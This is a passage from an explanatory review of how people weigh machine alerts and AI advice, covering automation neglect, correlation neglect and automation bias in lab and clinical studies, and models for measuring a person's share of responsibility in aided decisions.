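Students differed widely from one another. By the last 25 trials, 16 of them followed more than 90 percent of alarms without checking, and 15 did so for fewer than 10 percent. The group's average seemed to be moving towards probability matching, but most individuals were near one of these extremes. The same kind of mixture could explain why probability matching predicted average performance so well in the dot task. The students who rarely followed alarms without checking may have checked the photographs after every alarm and then acted on it, so they were not necessarily under-using the alarms.

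Practice does not always change how people use an aid. In the digit search by Wiczorek and colleagues, compliance and reliance were about the same in the first and second hundred aided trials. Among students with the better cues, joint d′ rose from 2.05 to 2.39, but d′ without cues rose by almost as much, from 0.88 to 1.18, so the improvement came mostly from reading the blurred images better. Their joint d′ was still below the 3.03 they could have reached by following the cues and ignoring the images.

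The longest study, *A longitudinal approach for understanding algorithm use*, followed 401 people who made financial predictions for 18 days. They tended to use an algorithm's advice less when the advice was inaccurate. That is often sensible, but it does not show whether people learn to give an accurate alert its full weight.

### Wanting to contribute

People may also want to take part in the decision even when they know that the aid is better. Wiczorek and Meyer came to favour this explanation after the confidence-versus-trust hypothesis failed. They suggest that people see an aid as a teammate, so they feel they should accept some of its advice and contribute something themselves. This would lead people to over-use poor aids and under-use good ones.

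Wiczorek and Meyer compare their results with an earlier study of advice between people. In that study, experts accepted about 20 percent of novices' advice, perhaps because rejecting all of it seemed rude, while novices accepted at most 40 percent of experts' advice. Wiczorek and Meyer did not ask their students whether they wanted to contribute, and did not vary who was responsible for the task. The explanation is therefore a conjecture, and it fits their data less well if the students did not really over-use the weaker aid.

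Experiments on forecasting give some indirect support to the idea that people misjudge themselves. Participants in *Algorithm Aversion* were more willing to bet on the model when the alternative was another person's forecasts rather than their own. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. They may have wanted some control, or they may have mistakenly believed that their adjustments improved the forecasts.

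*Beyond algorithm aversion* (2025) treats the choice as a trade in which people give up control for better results. Its three experiments, with 841 people, concern financial and romantic decisions. They measure whom people allow to decide, not how much weight people give a signal when they make the final decision themselves.

To test whether people overrule an aid because they want to contribute, an experimenter could pay everyone for the joint result and tell half of them that their only job is to catch the aid's mistakes. If that half overruled a good aid less often than the other half, and both believed it was equally accurate, the wish to contribute would explain the difference. None of the experiments on alerts described here has done this.

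### Fearing blame

Someone who follows a machine that turns out to be wrong may have to explain why she did not use her own judgement. Dietvorst and colleagues cite research in which people judged professionals more harshly for seeking advice from an algorithm than from a human. Almog's experiment with freelancers is the best evidence that such concerns reduce use. Workers followed the machine less when an evaluator could see them doing so. But they risked looking dependent or unskilled, which is not quite the same as being blamed for a particular mistake.

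Fear of blame can also lead people to use alerts more, as in McLaughlin and Spiess's model of a judge who fears being blamed for wrongly overruling a recommendation. Whether it raises or lowers use depends on which mistake is harder to defend, and this may differ between a factory, a hospital and a court.

*When it really matters* (2026) reports a laboratory experiment in which people were less willing to use an algorithm when the decision was particularly important, even though the algorithm was recognisably better than a human expert. In the earlier study of human advice, people accepted more advice when the task was important. This difference might arise because a human adviser can share the blame, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure.

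Fear of blame cannot explain most of the under-use in the laboratory, because nobody in the dot or bar tasks had to justify following the aid. The students judging bars also had a better chance of winning money if they used it well. At work, fear of blame could increase under-use or reduce it.

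## Is machine advice under-used outside the laboratory?

Most people in the experiments so far were students or online volunteers who judged dots, bars or faces. Professionals might use machine advice better, because they have years of practice, they often have information about a case that the machine lacks, and their mistakes can hurt someone. In the most thorough experiment, radiologists also gave the advice too little weight, but it still made some of their judgements worse.

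### Radiologists with a good tool

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients at Stanford. The radiologists read some X-rays with an AI tool's predictions, some with the patient's clinical history, some with both and some with neither. The tool used only the X-ray and gave a probability for each condition instead of a yes-or-no alert. Some radiologists read the same X-rays with and without the tool, so the researchers could see how much it changed their diagnoses.

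Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so "accurate" here means close to the pooled opinion of five experienced chest specialists. By that standard, the tool was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists. Given one patient with a condition and one without, the tool would assign a higher probability to the patient with the condition 85 percent of the time, which corresponds to a d′ of about 1.5. Perfectly combining the tool's output with a radiologist's own reading would raise this to 88 percent.

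When the radiologists saw the tool's predictions, their estimates moved 18 percent closer to the tool's, but on average became no more accurate. Seeing clinical history, by contrast, reduced their error by 4 percent. Paying some of them for accuracy made no significant difference, and in a closing survey only 16 percent thought the tool was inaccurate.

To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues estimated two weights:

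log odds with the tool = b × evidence from the tool + d × log odds without the tool

Someone who combined independent evidence perfectly would have a b and a d of 1. The radiologists had a b of 0.26 and a d of 0.88. With that b, evidence from the tool that should have multiplied the odds of disease by 10 multiplied them by only about 1.8. The researchers call this automation neglect.

The 0.26 comes from a model in which radiologists treat the tool's evidence as unrelated to their own, although both come largely from the same X-ray. If the calculation counts only what the tool adds to a radiologist's own assessment, b is 0.53. That version fits the radiologists' answers less well, but 0.53 is close to the result of the dot experiments, where people gave the aid 48 percent of the best weight. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also found automation neglect in an experiment where the AI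 gave a verbal recommendation instead of a probability.

Giving the tool too little weight cannot be the whole explanation for the radiologists' results. An inspector who underweights a good light still adjusts her judgment in the right direction, only not far enough, so the decisions it changes improve on average. The radiologists should therefore have gained something. Instead, the tool helped them when it gave a condition a probability near zero and harmed them when the probability was in the middle of the range.

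### Counting the same evidence twice

When a radiologist and a tool assess the same shadow on an X-ray, their assessments are not independent. Treating them as independent is called correlation neglect, and it can move people's judgments in the wrong direction.

Suppose one patient in ten has a condition, the radiologist and the tool each have a d′ of 2, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5. The radiologist sees a suspicious X-ray and puts the probability of the condition at 45 percent. The tool then reports 21 percent, which is twice the usual rate and so, taken alone, is evidence for the condition. But when an X-ray looks this suspicious to her, the tool is slightly more likely to report 21 percent for a patient without the condition than for one with it, so she should lower her estimate to 43 percent. If she treats the tool's errors as independent of her own and gives its report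 the weight of 0.26, she raises her estimate to 51 percent. She has given the tool too little weight, yet her estimate is further from the right answer than it was before she saw the report.

The radiologists' estimates followed this pattern. When the tool reported between 20 and 60 percent, they raised their estimates on average, although the best use of the tool would have lowered them. Agarwal and colleagues sorted the readings by the predicted effect of correlation neglect. In the quarter of readings where the neglect should do no harm, the tool reduced the average error by 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the 22 percent where it should push people the wrong way, the error rose by 0.042. In the rest, where people would move the right way but might go too far, the error rose by 0.032. These effects nearly cancel out, which explains why the overall average did not change.

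Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, worked out when this mistake matters. In their model, the benefit of advice is the value of what it adds to the person's own information, minus a penalty for using it badly. The penalty depends on the overlap, the share of the AI's information that the person already has:

- If the overlap is low, people gain from the advice even though they neglect the correlation.
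- At an intermediate overlap, a weak AI makes people worse, and only a fairly strong one makes them better.
- If the overlap is high, showing people the advice is never the best arrangement. The person should decide alone until the AI is good enough to decide alone.

In all three cases, the AI alone eventually does best if it keeps improving and people do not learn to use it better, though training might help them do so.

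The radiology data support the same conclusion. For one common finding, Agarwal and colleagues calculated who should decide each case, given how radiologists actually behaved. They found that even if a missed diagnosis were extremely harmful, radiologists should handle only about half of the cases, most of them without seeing the tool's prediction. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, many more cases should go to a radiologist with the tool. Pranav Rajpurkar, who helped run the experiment, and the physician Eric Topol have since argued for separating the roles of radiologists and AI, in an editorial described by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025).

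### Experts who do worse than the machine alone

Comparing accuracy helps to tell the two errors apart. If an assisted expert is less accurate than the machine would have been on the same cases, she did more harm than good by departing from its advice. If she is less accurate than she would have been alone, the advice did more harm than good.

A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone covered 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023, with 370 effects. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) gives the meta-analysis's main figures in Hedges' g, which measures differences in standard deviations. People working with AI did better than people alone (0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (−0.23). When the AI alone was better than the people alone, the combination did worse than the AI (−0.54). When the people were better, the combination did better than either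 alone (0.46).

In one example quoted in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), the AI was right 73 percent of the time, people alone 55 percent and people with the AI 69 percent. Working with the AI gave people most of the available gain, but they would have done better by always copying its answer. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that the losses relative to the better partner, human or AI, came from decision tasks, while people creating content gained from working with AI. It also notes that the experiments from 2022 and 2023, taken by themselves, show no overall loss or gain on this comparison.

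Later studies of clinicians mostly show the same pattern for decisions. *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (2026) reanalysed 8,723 readings from six clinical settings. In all six, clinicians did better with a model's support than without it, but worse than the model alone. For melanoma, the improvement with support was about four times as large as the remaining gap between the clinicians and the model. Some clinicians saw the same case more than once, so memory may have affected the comparison.

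The shortfall was larger in *RareLens* (2026), a study of rare diseases. The model completed 21.3 percent of cases successfully from start to finish, while physicians completed 10.0 percent with its help and 0.8 percent without it. In *First, do NOHARM* (2025), physicians with an AI assistant also scored below leading language models. One reason is that the physicians left many of the assistant's appropriate recommendations out of their answers. If they had included every recommendation it gave them, their scores would have risen above the assistant's. The transcripts are unusually direct evidence of under-use, because the researchers could see which advice the physicians had read and not used.

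In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), the median specialist scoring sleep recordings took up about 46 percent of an AI's signal, and individuals ranged from 10 to 78 percent. The specialists typically did no better than the AI alone at marking individual arousals, which are brief disturbances in sleep. But when they used the AI to check their work afterwards, they often beat it on the total counts that matter to doctors.

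Other results are more favourable to the assisted expert. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2024 trial in which physicians scored a median of 76 percent on difficult cases with GPT-4 and 74 percent without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent, though the trial did not test why. But in a later trial of treatment decisions, doctors with a chatbot did as well as the chatbot alone (Stanford, 2025). In *From Tool to Teammate*, 70 clinicians worked with a system that compared their diagnosis with its own and pointed out disagreements. They scored 82 or 85 percent, depending on whether they or the system gave an opinion first, against 75 percent with conventional resources. The AI alone scored 90 percent, but the difference between it and the assisted clinicians could have been due to chance.

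People working with AI can also do better than the best AI alone. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered questions with the help of language models and got 81.7 percent right. People alone got just over a third right, and the best AI available to a team on each question got about three quarters right. *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* describes a similar result in coding, where the AI alone solved 0.67 percent of the tasks, people alone 18.89 percent, and the two together 31.11 percent.

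Clinicians with language models outperform clinicians without them on several diagnostic measures, according to 2026 meta-analyses summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026). The size of the benefit varies a lot, and journals may have been more likely to publish successful studies. These reviews compare clinicians with and without the models, so they do not rule out that clinicians who have the models under-use their advice.

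### Following the machine into mistakes

There is also strong evidence for the opposite error, automation bias, which is the tendency to accept a machine's advice in place of one's own careful judgement. It can take the form of undue compliance or undue reliance.

The clearest cases of over-reliance are those in which people had better information in front of them. Alberdi and colleagues describe flight-simulator studies by Skitka and colleagues, who told participants that an automated aid could fail but that all the other instruments were completely reliable. Participants should therefore have ignored the aid whenever it disagreed with the instruments, but many followed it.

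Wrong advice can also mislead experienced professionals. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers had made 12 of the 40 suggestions wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. Among very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent.

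Computer-aided detection marks suspicious areas on a scan, but it can mislead people. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, Kunar (2022) summarises her earlier experiments with trained volunteers. The volunteers found more cancers when the prompts were correct, but missed many more when a prompt was in the wrong place or absent. She attributes this to people coming to depend on the prompts instead of their own judgement.

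In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), clinicians made the right treatment decision 62 percent of the time on their own and 50 percent of the time when they saw inaccurate AI predictions. Withholding those predictions raised accuracy only to 55 percent, because clinicians then left more patients who needed treatment untreated. Perhaps they took the missing prediction as reassurance. *AI Consilium* describes another experiment, by Jabbour and colleagues, in which systematically biased advice made clinicians less accurate, even when they saw visual explanations of the advice.

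People also accept wrong answers from language models. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), specialists made a diagnosis and could revise it after seeing an AI agent's suggestions. Some replaced correct diagnoses with wrong ones, though every specialist corrected more mistakes than they added. The successful teams in *AI, Take the Wheel* sometimes did the same, and only 7.7 percent of their final answers differed from both of their AI systems' answers.

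Some of this has little to do with machines. *Source-Dependent Deference* also describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which humans wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as AI advice. Inaccurate advice made people less accurate whether or not it had the AI label.

### How the same person can do both

Most of these experiments measure automation bias on the cases where the machine is wrong, and even a person who uses an alert perfectly can accept most of its mistakes.

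The factory inspector with a d′ of 1 catches 69 percent of defects on her own. If she uses her light optimally, she catches only 7 percent of the defects that it wrongly marks green. If she gives it about half the optimal weight, she catches 31 percent of them. A researcher who studied only the light's mistakes would see her detection rate fall from 69 to 31 percent and diagnose automation bias, even though her decisions as a whole show that she under-uses the light.

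The radiologists rating mammograms may be a real example of under-use. The suggestions were right in 28 of the 40 cases, or 70 percent. From the rates above, the inexperienced radiologists were right about 62 percent of the time. They accepted so much wrong advice that their results seem to show clear automation bias, yet they would have been right more often if they had accepted every suggestion. The very experienced radiologists were right about 71 percent of the time, slightly more often than the suggestions.

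Some of the dependence on prompts that Kunar observed was also justified. In her 2022 experiments, each set of 1,000 mammograms included 695 without a prompt, and only 20 of those contained a cancer. The absence of a prompt was therefore correct 97 percent of the time, so people should be a little less willing to search for a cancer when they see no prompt. More misses on those 20 images prove over-use only if they outweigh the gains on the other images, or are so much more serious that using the prompts does harm overall.

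People can also give advice too little weight and still let it reduce their effort, so that they rely too much on judgments they have checked less. In an online fact-checking experiment reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026), participants responded too weakly to the AI's predictions and put in less effort when the AI was confident. An earlier version of the paper attributes the weak response more to participants' overconfidence in their own information than to doubts about the AI.

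Chen and colleagues used a model of yes-or-no decisions to show that less effort need not make decisions worse. So when an alert about a single condition makes people less accurate on average, a sensible choice to save effort cannot be the whole reason, at least under the model's assumptions about the effort needed to get information.

When there are more possible conditions, even a sensible response to advice can do harm. If there are four or more, for example, advice may draw a doctor's attention from a serious distinction to a less important one. In the model, as advice becomes more informative, the quality of decisions can first fall and then rise.

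*Does AI Crowd Out Context?* may show a related effect among radiologists, in an experiment with chest X-rays and clinical histories. Without AI, the history improved their judgements most in the cases where it was most informative. When they also saw the AI's predictions, this relationship reversed, and their judgements moved further from the benchmark in those cases. Some reduction in the history's benefit is reasonable, because a good prediction leaves less for it to add, but the history was the only information they had that the AI lacked. Agarwal and colleagues found no such effect on average in their radiology experiment, but an average could hide an effect limited to certain cases.

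### What favours each error

The relative ability of the person and the machine matters most, because people adjust too little to the machine's quality. This fits Vaccaro and colleagues' finding that combinations of people and AI fell short mainly when the AI was better than the person. The mammogram ratings suggest that experience also protects people against wrong advice, though it did not protect them completely.

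A heavy workload can lead people to rely too much on a tool and dismiss its prompts at the same time. Alberdi and colleagues point out that a reader who has to explain away many false prompts has less time to search the rest of the image. She may then miss a cancer that the tool also missed, even if she did not trust the tool. A busy reader may also want stronger evidence before acting on something the tool has not marked. For example, she may wait to see whether the tool marks a borderline shadow that would normally lead her to recall the patient. Meanwhile, she may start to dismiss prompts because there are too many to follow up.

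People who can see the raw evidence can use it to overrule the machine, and they often give it too much weight. Without it, they can do little except follow or ignore the advice. The order in which people see the evidence and the advice also matters. In Kunar's second experiment, people missed fewer cancers when they always searched the image before seeing the prompts than when both appeared together, and they raised no more false alarms. But when they could choose whether to see the prompts, they chose to see them in only 34 percent of trials.

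Raw evidence helps only if people look at it. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) reports that, in a simulated hiring task, people who checked an AI's recommendations more thoroughly chose more suitable applicants. Warning them that the system could make errors led them to check more, but reminding them of their responsibility for the decision did not. The link between checking and better choices is a correlation, and more conscientious people may do both.

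Finally, some bad advice is easier to spot. A person who knows the answer to a question, or can recognise it, can reject a language model's wrong answers and keep its right ones. That may be why the question-answering teams beat the best AI. Someone without that knowledge gains much less. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested 1,298 people in the UK and found that they did no better with chatbots than with an online search or their own judgement, although the models do well on medical benchmarks.

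### Overridden alerts in hospitals

A high dismissal rate does not by itself show that clinicians under-use alerts, because ignoring most alerts can be right when the events they warn of are rare.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed the use of a yes-or-no alert across a hospital system. The tool checked 117,063 scans, read by 389 radiologists, for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. When it flagged a possible clot, it moved the scan to the front of the queue and showed a bright orange alert. Radiologists agreed with 84 percent of these alerts and with 97 percent of the tool's negative results. They rejected 30 percent of the alerts in the first year and 12 percent by the second.

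Whether rejecting 30 percent of alerts was too many depends on how many were false. In a meta-analysis that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cite, tools of this kind caught 88 percent of clots and wrongly flagged 14 percent of clear scans. If one scan in five contains a clot, 39 percent of such a tool's alerts are false, so radiologists who reject only 30 percent are accepting some false ones. A rejection rate of 12 percent would match the share of false alerts only if more than half of all scans contained a clot. The hospital's tool may have been much more accurate than this average, in which case even 12 percent could be too many.

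So the fall from 30 to 12 percent may mean that radiologists learned how good the tool was, or that they stopped checking it properly. Neither patient mortality, which stayed about the same, nor follow-up scans show which explanation is right. Only 3.8 percent of patients had a follow-up scan within 30 days, doctors chose which patients to scan again, and a clot could have dissolved in the meantime.

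Two groups of radiologists each agreed with the tool 81 percent of the time when it flagged a clot, but one group inspected only 8 percent of the alerts by moving the cursor over them, while the other inspected 45 percent. The first group may have been ignoring the alerts, and the second may have been examining them critically. Some radiologists rejected half of the flagged clots, while others rejected almost none. Unless their patients or skills were very different, some of them must have been giving the tool too much or too little weight.

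The way a hospital introduces an alert may also change how often staff dismiss it. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, model people as following a tool more when they see its advice on more of their cases, and less when it issues many warnings or makes visible errors. They cite research on alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in which even a few bad predictions could cause alert fatigue. If people behave this way, a trial that shows alerts for only half of the patients may underestimate how often staff would follow them in everyday use.

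To prove that clinicians under-use alerts, a hospital would need to know which dismissed alerts were correct and how strong the clinician's own evidence was in each case. It could get closer to knowing this by having clinicians record a judgement before the alert appears and by testing a random sample of the patients whose alerts they dismiss.

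## How can the human share in an aided decision be measured?

Suppose the factory inspector accepts an item under a green light and it turns out to be defective. Whether she is responsible depends on the kind of responsibility in question:

- Role responsibility covers the duties of her job. She is there to stop defective items, so she answers for those that leave the factory.
- Causal responsibility is how much her own action contributed to the result.
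- Legal responsibility, or liability, settles who must pay compensation or face punishment.
- Moral responsibility concerns whether she deserves blame. Beckers, in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, describes the common view that this requires both that her action caused the outcome and that she was in some way aware of its possible moral consequences.

A person can have much of one kind of responsibility and little of another. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, point out that an operator may have a duty to prevent accidents but no authority to take the necessary steps. Even an operator with full authority may depend so heavily on a machine that her own judgement hardly changes what happens. The inspector, for example, may overrule her light, but if she uses it well she will rarely have reason to.

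The ResQu model measures only causal responsibility. It calculates the human share, which is the part of the variation in a person's decisions that the machine's output does not determine.

### Measuring uncertainty

The model measures variation with entropy, a quantity from information theory. Entropy is the amount of uncertainty about something before anyone observes it. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 90 percent of the time has only 0.47 bits, because anyone who guesses heads will usually be right, and a coin with two heads has none. The formula adds up a term for each possible result x, where p(x) is its probability:

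H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Let X be the inspector's action and Y the colour of her light. H(X) is then an observer's uncertainty about her next decision if the observer knows only how often she rejects items. H(X|Y), the conditional entropy, is the average uncertainty that remains once the observer has also seen the light. The human share is the ratio of the two:

human share = H(X|Y) / H(X)

The share ranges from 0, when the colour of the light always reveals what she will do, to 1, or 100 percent, when the colour reveals nothing about it.

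The full model also covers machines that gather information, choose an action or carry it out. In those cases, it divides up the uncertainty about the final action. With an alert, the person always takes the final action, so the formula above is enough.

### The inspector's share, step by step

As before, 40 percent of items are defective, the inspector has a d′ of 1 and her light has a d′ of 2.3. If she uses the best cutoffs, −1.95 after a red light and +1.95 after a green one, her decisions on 10,000 items look like this:

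| | She rejects | She accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red light | 4,169 | 81 | 4,250 |
| Green light | 75 | 5,675 | 5,750 |

The calculation has four steps:

1. She rejects 42.4 percent of all items. The entropy of her decisions, H(X), is 0.983 bits, almost as much as for a fair coin.
2. After a red light she accepts only 1.9 percent of items, which leaves 0.136 bits of uncertainty. After a green light she rejects 1.3 percent, which leaves 0.101 bits.
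3. The light is red for 42.5 percent of items and green for 57.5 percent. The average remaining uncertainty, H(X|Y), is therefore 0.425 × 0.136 + 0.575 × 0.101, or 0.116 bits.
4. Dividing 0.116 by 0.983 gives a human share of 12 percent.

If she moves her cutoffs only to −1 and +1, she accepts 11 percent of the items with a red light and rejects 9 percent of those with a green light. The remaining uncertainty rises to 0.459 bits and her share to 46.5 percent.

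Her share differs from the percentage of decisions in which she overrules the light. At the best cutoffs, she overrules it on 1.6 percent of items and has a 12 percent share. At cutoffs of ±1, those figures rise to 9.7 and 46.5 percent. Entropy rises steeply with the first few exceptions to a rule, so even rare disagreements add a lot to her share.

| What the inspector does | Cutoffs (red, green) | Correct decisions | Disagreements with the light per 10,000 items | Human share |
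|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the light | 0, 0 | 69.1% | 3,564 | 94% |
| Shifts her cutoffs about half as far as she should | −1, +1 | 85.5% | 970 | 46.5% |
| Shifts them by the best amount | −1.95, +1.95 | 87.8% | 156 | 12% |
| Always follows the light | none | 87.5% | 0 | 0% |

### A large share can be good or bad

In the table, a larger share for the inspector mostly goes with worse decisions, but only because the light is a much better detector than she is. If her d′ were 2.3 and the light's were 1, ignoring the light would still give her a share of 94 percent, but she would be right far more often than if she always followed it.

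The formula does not include whether an item is really defective, so the share measures how little the inspector's actions depend on the light, not whether her departures from it helped. An inspector who tossed a coin for every item would have a share of 100 percent and be right half the time. One who always did the opposite of what the light indicated would be right only 12.5 percent of the time, but her share would be 0 because the light would still determine everything she did.

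An inspector who never looks at the light has a share of 94 percent, not 100, because she and the light both respond to the same defects. They therefore agree more often than they would by chance, and the formula treats this agreement as if it came from the light.

The effect is larger for more skilled people. An inspector who made no mistakes and never looked at the light would have a share of only 55 percent, because the light is right so often that its colour predicts most of her decisions. Douer and Meyer conclude that the share approaches 100 percent when the person is far more sensitive than the machine. That is true if the machine is nearly useless, but not if it is good and the person is nearly perfect.

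Shared evidence distorts the result further. The model assumes that the person and the machine observe unrelated properties of the same object, such as its appearance and its electromagnetic signature. If a light instead measured exactly what the inspector sees, with the same errors and cutoff, she would agree with it on every item. The model would then give her a share of 0, even if she had covered the light and made every decision without it.

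These examples are less troubling if we take the share to be what the person adds beyond what the machine's output predicts, which Douer and Meyer describe as the person's unique contribution. Someone who knew only the colours of the light could have guessed many of the perfect inspector's decisions. But the share cannot show how much the light influenced her. That would require comparing her decisions on similar items with and without the light.

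### The best share, the actual share and the felt share

In their experiments with rectangles, Douer and Meyer distinguish three values. Theoretical responsibility is the share a person would have if she made the best possible use of the alert. For the inspector, this is 12 percent. Measured responsibility is the share calculated from what people actually do. It averaged 46 percent for students in the inspector's position, close to the result for cutoffs of ±1.

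Subjective responsibility is how much people feel they contributed. For example, the students rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that they had relied more on the system than on their own abilities. These ratings are not percentages, so researchers have to rescale them before comparing them with the other two values.

The theoretical share falls as the machine gets better and rises as the person does. Douer and Meyer illustrate this with a weapon system that classifies objects as targets or non-targets and leaves the decision to fire to an operator. In their example, the operator's share is below 20 percent when the machine's d′ is more than twice hers, and close to 0 when it is more than three times hers. If the two are equally good, her share is 40 to 60 percent when both are accurate and 60 to 80 percent when both are poor, because a poor machine gives her little reason to change her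 mind.

The human share also depends on the machine's cutoff. In the same example, an operator whose machine has three times her sensitivity should have a share of less than 10 percent if the machine's cutoff reflects the same weighting of the two kinds of mistake as her own. If the machine's setting differs from the one she would prefer by a factor of more than ten, her best share rises to between 40 and 50 percent, so she has good reason to disregard much of what the machine recommends even though it is accurate.

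Similarly, if only 1 percent of items are defective and nobody resets the light, the factory inspector's best share is 75 percent instead of 12 percent, because she should ignore nearly all the alarms. A large share therefore indicates under-use only if it is larger than the theoretical share for the same conditions.

Douer and Meyer say the theoretical share describes how a perfectly rational person who knows the machine's properties would behave, and is a benchmark for the best use of the machine. They write that they "do not prescribe, recommend or criticize" ways of involving people. A share of 12 percent does not mean that the inspector deserves 12 percent of the blame for a missed defect, or that her employer should keep her share at 12 percent if the machine or the job changes.

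They do suggest that the three values could help courts and regulators see when someone with heavy duties has little real influence. This is a reasonable way to judge how an employer has set up a job, but a weaker basis for judging one person's mistake, because the share is an average over many events.

### What the calculation needs

The calculation requires stable behaviour. If the inspector learns to use the light in the morning and tires in the afternoon, a single figure for the day describes neither period well. Douer and Meyer recommend calculating the share repeatedly and checking whether it stabilises. In the rectangle experiments, they calculated it only from decisions that students made after practice.

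Measuring the share also requires knowing the relevant probabilities or observing enough decisions to estimate them. Fifty decisions by one person are too few when disagreements are rare. An inspector who uses the best cutoffs has about a 45 percent chance of never overruling the light in 50 items, and a direct count would then put her share at 0. If she overruled a single red light, the count would put it at about 12 percent. Averaging over many people, as the experiments did, reduces this problem. To calculate the theoretical share, a researcher also needs the machine's sensitivity and cutoff, the person's sensitivity, the frequency of events and the payoffs. Douer and Meyer argue that a rough ratio between the two sensitivities is often enough to narrow the answer to a useful range.

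The model does not account for how much time the operator has to respond. It assumes that she can always make and carry out her decision, so it gives the same human share for a weapon that fires only if she approves and one that fires unless she stops it. If she had only two seconds to respond, the difference between the two designs could matter a great deal.

### Would the result have been different?

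In 2011 the Swiss bank UBS lost more than 2 billion dollars through one trader's unauthorised deals. An inquiry found that the bank had failed to act on an earlier warning from its own systems, and its chief executive and two senior managers resigned. Measuring the average human share in aided decisions would not settle whether they should have resigned, because that depends on what people knew and did about that warning.

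One way to judge a single event is to ask whether the outcome would have changed if someone had acted differently. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, turned this into a number. An action is pivotal if changing it alone would have changed the outcome. If it was not pivotal, they count the smallest number of other changes, N, that would have made it so:

degree of responsibility = 1 / (N + 1)

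When a candidate wins an election by 6 votes to 5, each of the six supporters is pivotal and has a responsibility of 1. In an 11–0 win, each supporter has a responsibility of 1/6, because five others would have to switch their votes before that supporter became pivotal.

The inspector always makes the final decision, so her action is pivotal every time she lets a defect through, and her degree of responsibility is 1 even if she only copied the light. But the light can also have a degree of 1, since these degrees need not add up to 1. If she uses the best cutoffs, she misses about 489 defects in 10,000 items. In about 460 of those cases, the light was green and she would have rejected the item if the light had been red, so the light was pivotal too.

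Chockler and Halpern measure blame separately from responsibility, using what the person knew. Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, explains the difference with a firing squad of ten marksmen, only one of whom has a live bullet. That marksman has a responsibility of 1 for the death, and the others have 0. If none knows who has the live bullet, each has a degree of blame of 1/10, which is the responsibility each should expect to have.

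Suppose the inspector sees a green light above an item whose length is midway between the two averages. The length doesn't help her judge whether it is defective, so the probability of a defect is 8.7 percent, based on the green light alone. If she accepts the item and it is defective, her responsibility is 1, but her degree of blame is 0.087.

Douer and Meyer object that the pivotal measure treats events as certain and is applied in hindsight to one known set of actions, whereas designers need to know how much a person will contribute on average. This is a good reason to use the human share when designing a system, but not a reason to avoid the pivotal measure when examining a particular accident.

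The pivotal measure is also closer to how people judge others. In *Towards a computational model of responsibility judgments in sequential human-AI collaboration*, Tsirtsis, Gomez-Rodriguez and Gerstenberg showed 50 participants 16 simulated car journeys in which a human and an AI shared the driving and arrived too late. The journeys came in pairs that looked the same except for traffic on another road, which changed what would have happened if the human had chosen differently about who should drive. This difference affected how responsible participants held the human. Their judgements of the AI depended more on how much it had actually contributed to the failure.

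### Was the decision reasonable?

Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, extend their model to past events. If a person has used a machine many times, they apply the entropy formula to the record of that person's decisions. For a single event, they calculate an information share and a reasonableness score.

The information share compares three estimates of the probability of an event: one based only on the machine's output, one based only on what the person observed, and one that combines both in the best way. If the combined estimate is close to the machine's, the person contributed little. If it is close to her own, she contributed most of it. Formally,

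information share = D(combined, machine) / [D(combined, machine) + D(combined, person)]

where D is the Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

In their example, the machine has a sensitivity (d′) of 2 and the person 1.5, and one case in five is an event. The machine raises an alarm, which alone would put the probability of an event at 72 percent. The person's observation alone would put it at 1 percent. Together they give 8 percent. This combined estimate is at a distance of 0.58 from the machine's estimate and 0.16 from the person's, so the person's information share is 79 percent, even though the machine is more sensitive.

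The reasonableness score compares the expected payoff of the person's choice with that of the best choice:

reasonableness = e^(expected payoff of her choice − expected payoff of the best choice)

Here the person dismisses an alarm that turns out to be correct, and she loses 20 points. But when she made the decision, dismissing the alarm had an expected payoff of 7.6 points and acting on it had an expected payoff of −8.4, so her decision has a reasonableness of 100 percent.

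The inspector who accepted the midway item under a green light also scores 100 percent for reasonableness, but her information share is 0 because the item's length gave her no information.

Under-use gives a different result. Suppose her cutoff after a red light is −1, and she accepts an item with a length of −1.2. The item is 58 percent likely to be defective, and with her payoffs she should have rejected it. Her information share is 38 percent and her reasonableness is 40 percent. The information share is calculated as if she had combined the evidence in the best way, so it measures how much her observation should have counted, and only the reasonableness score reflects her poor decision.

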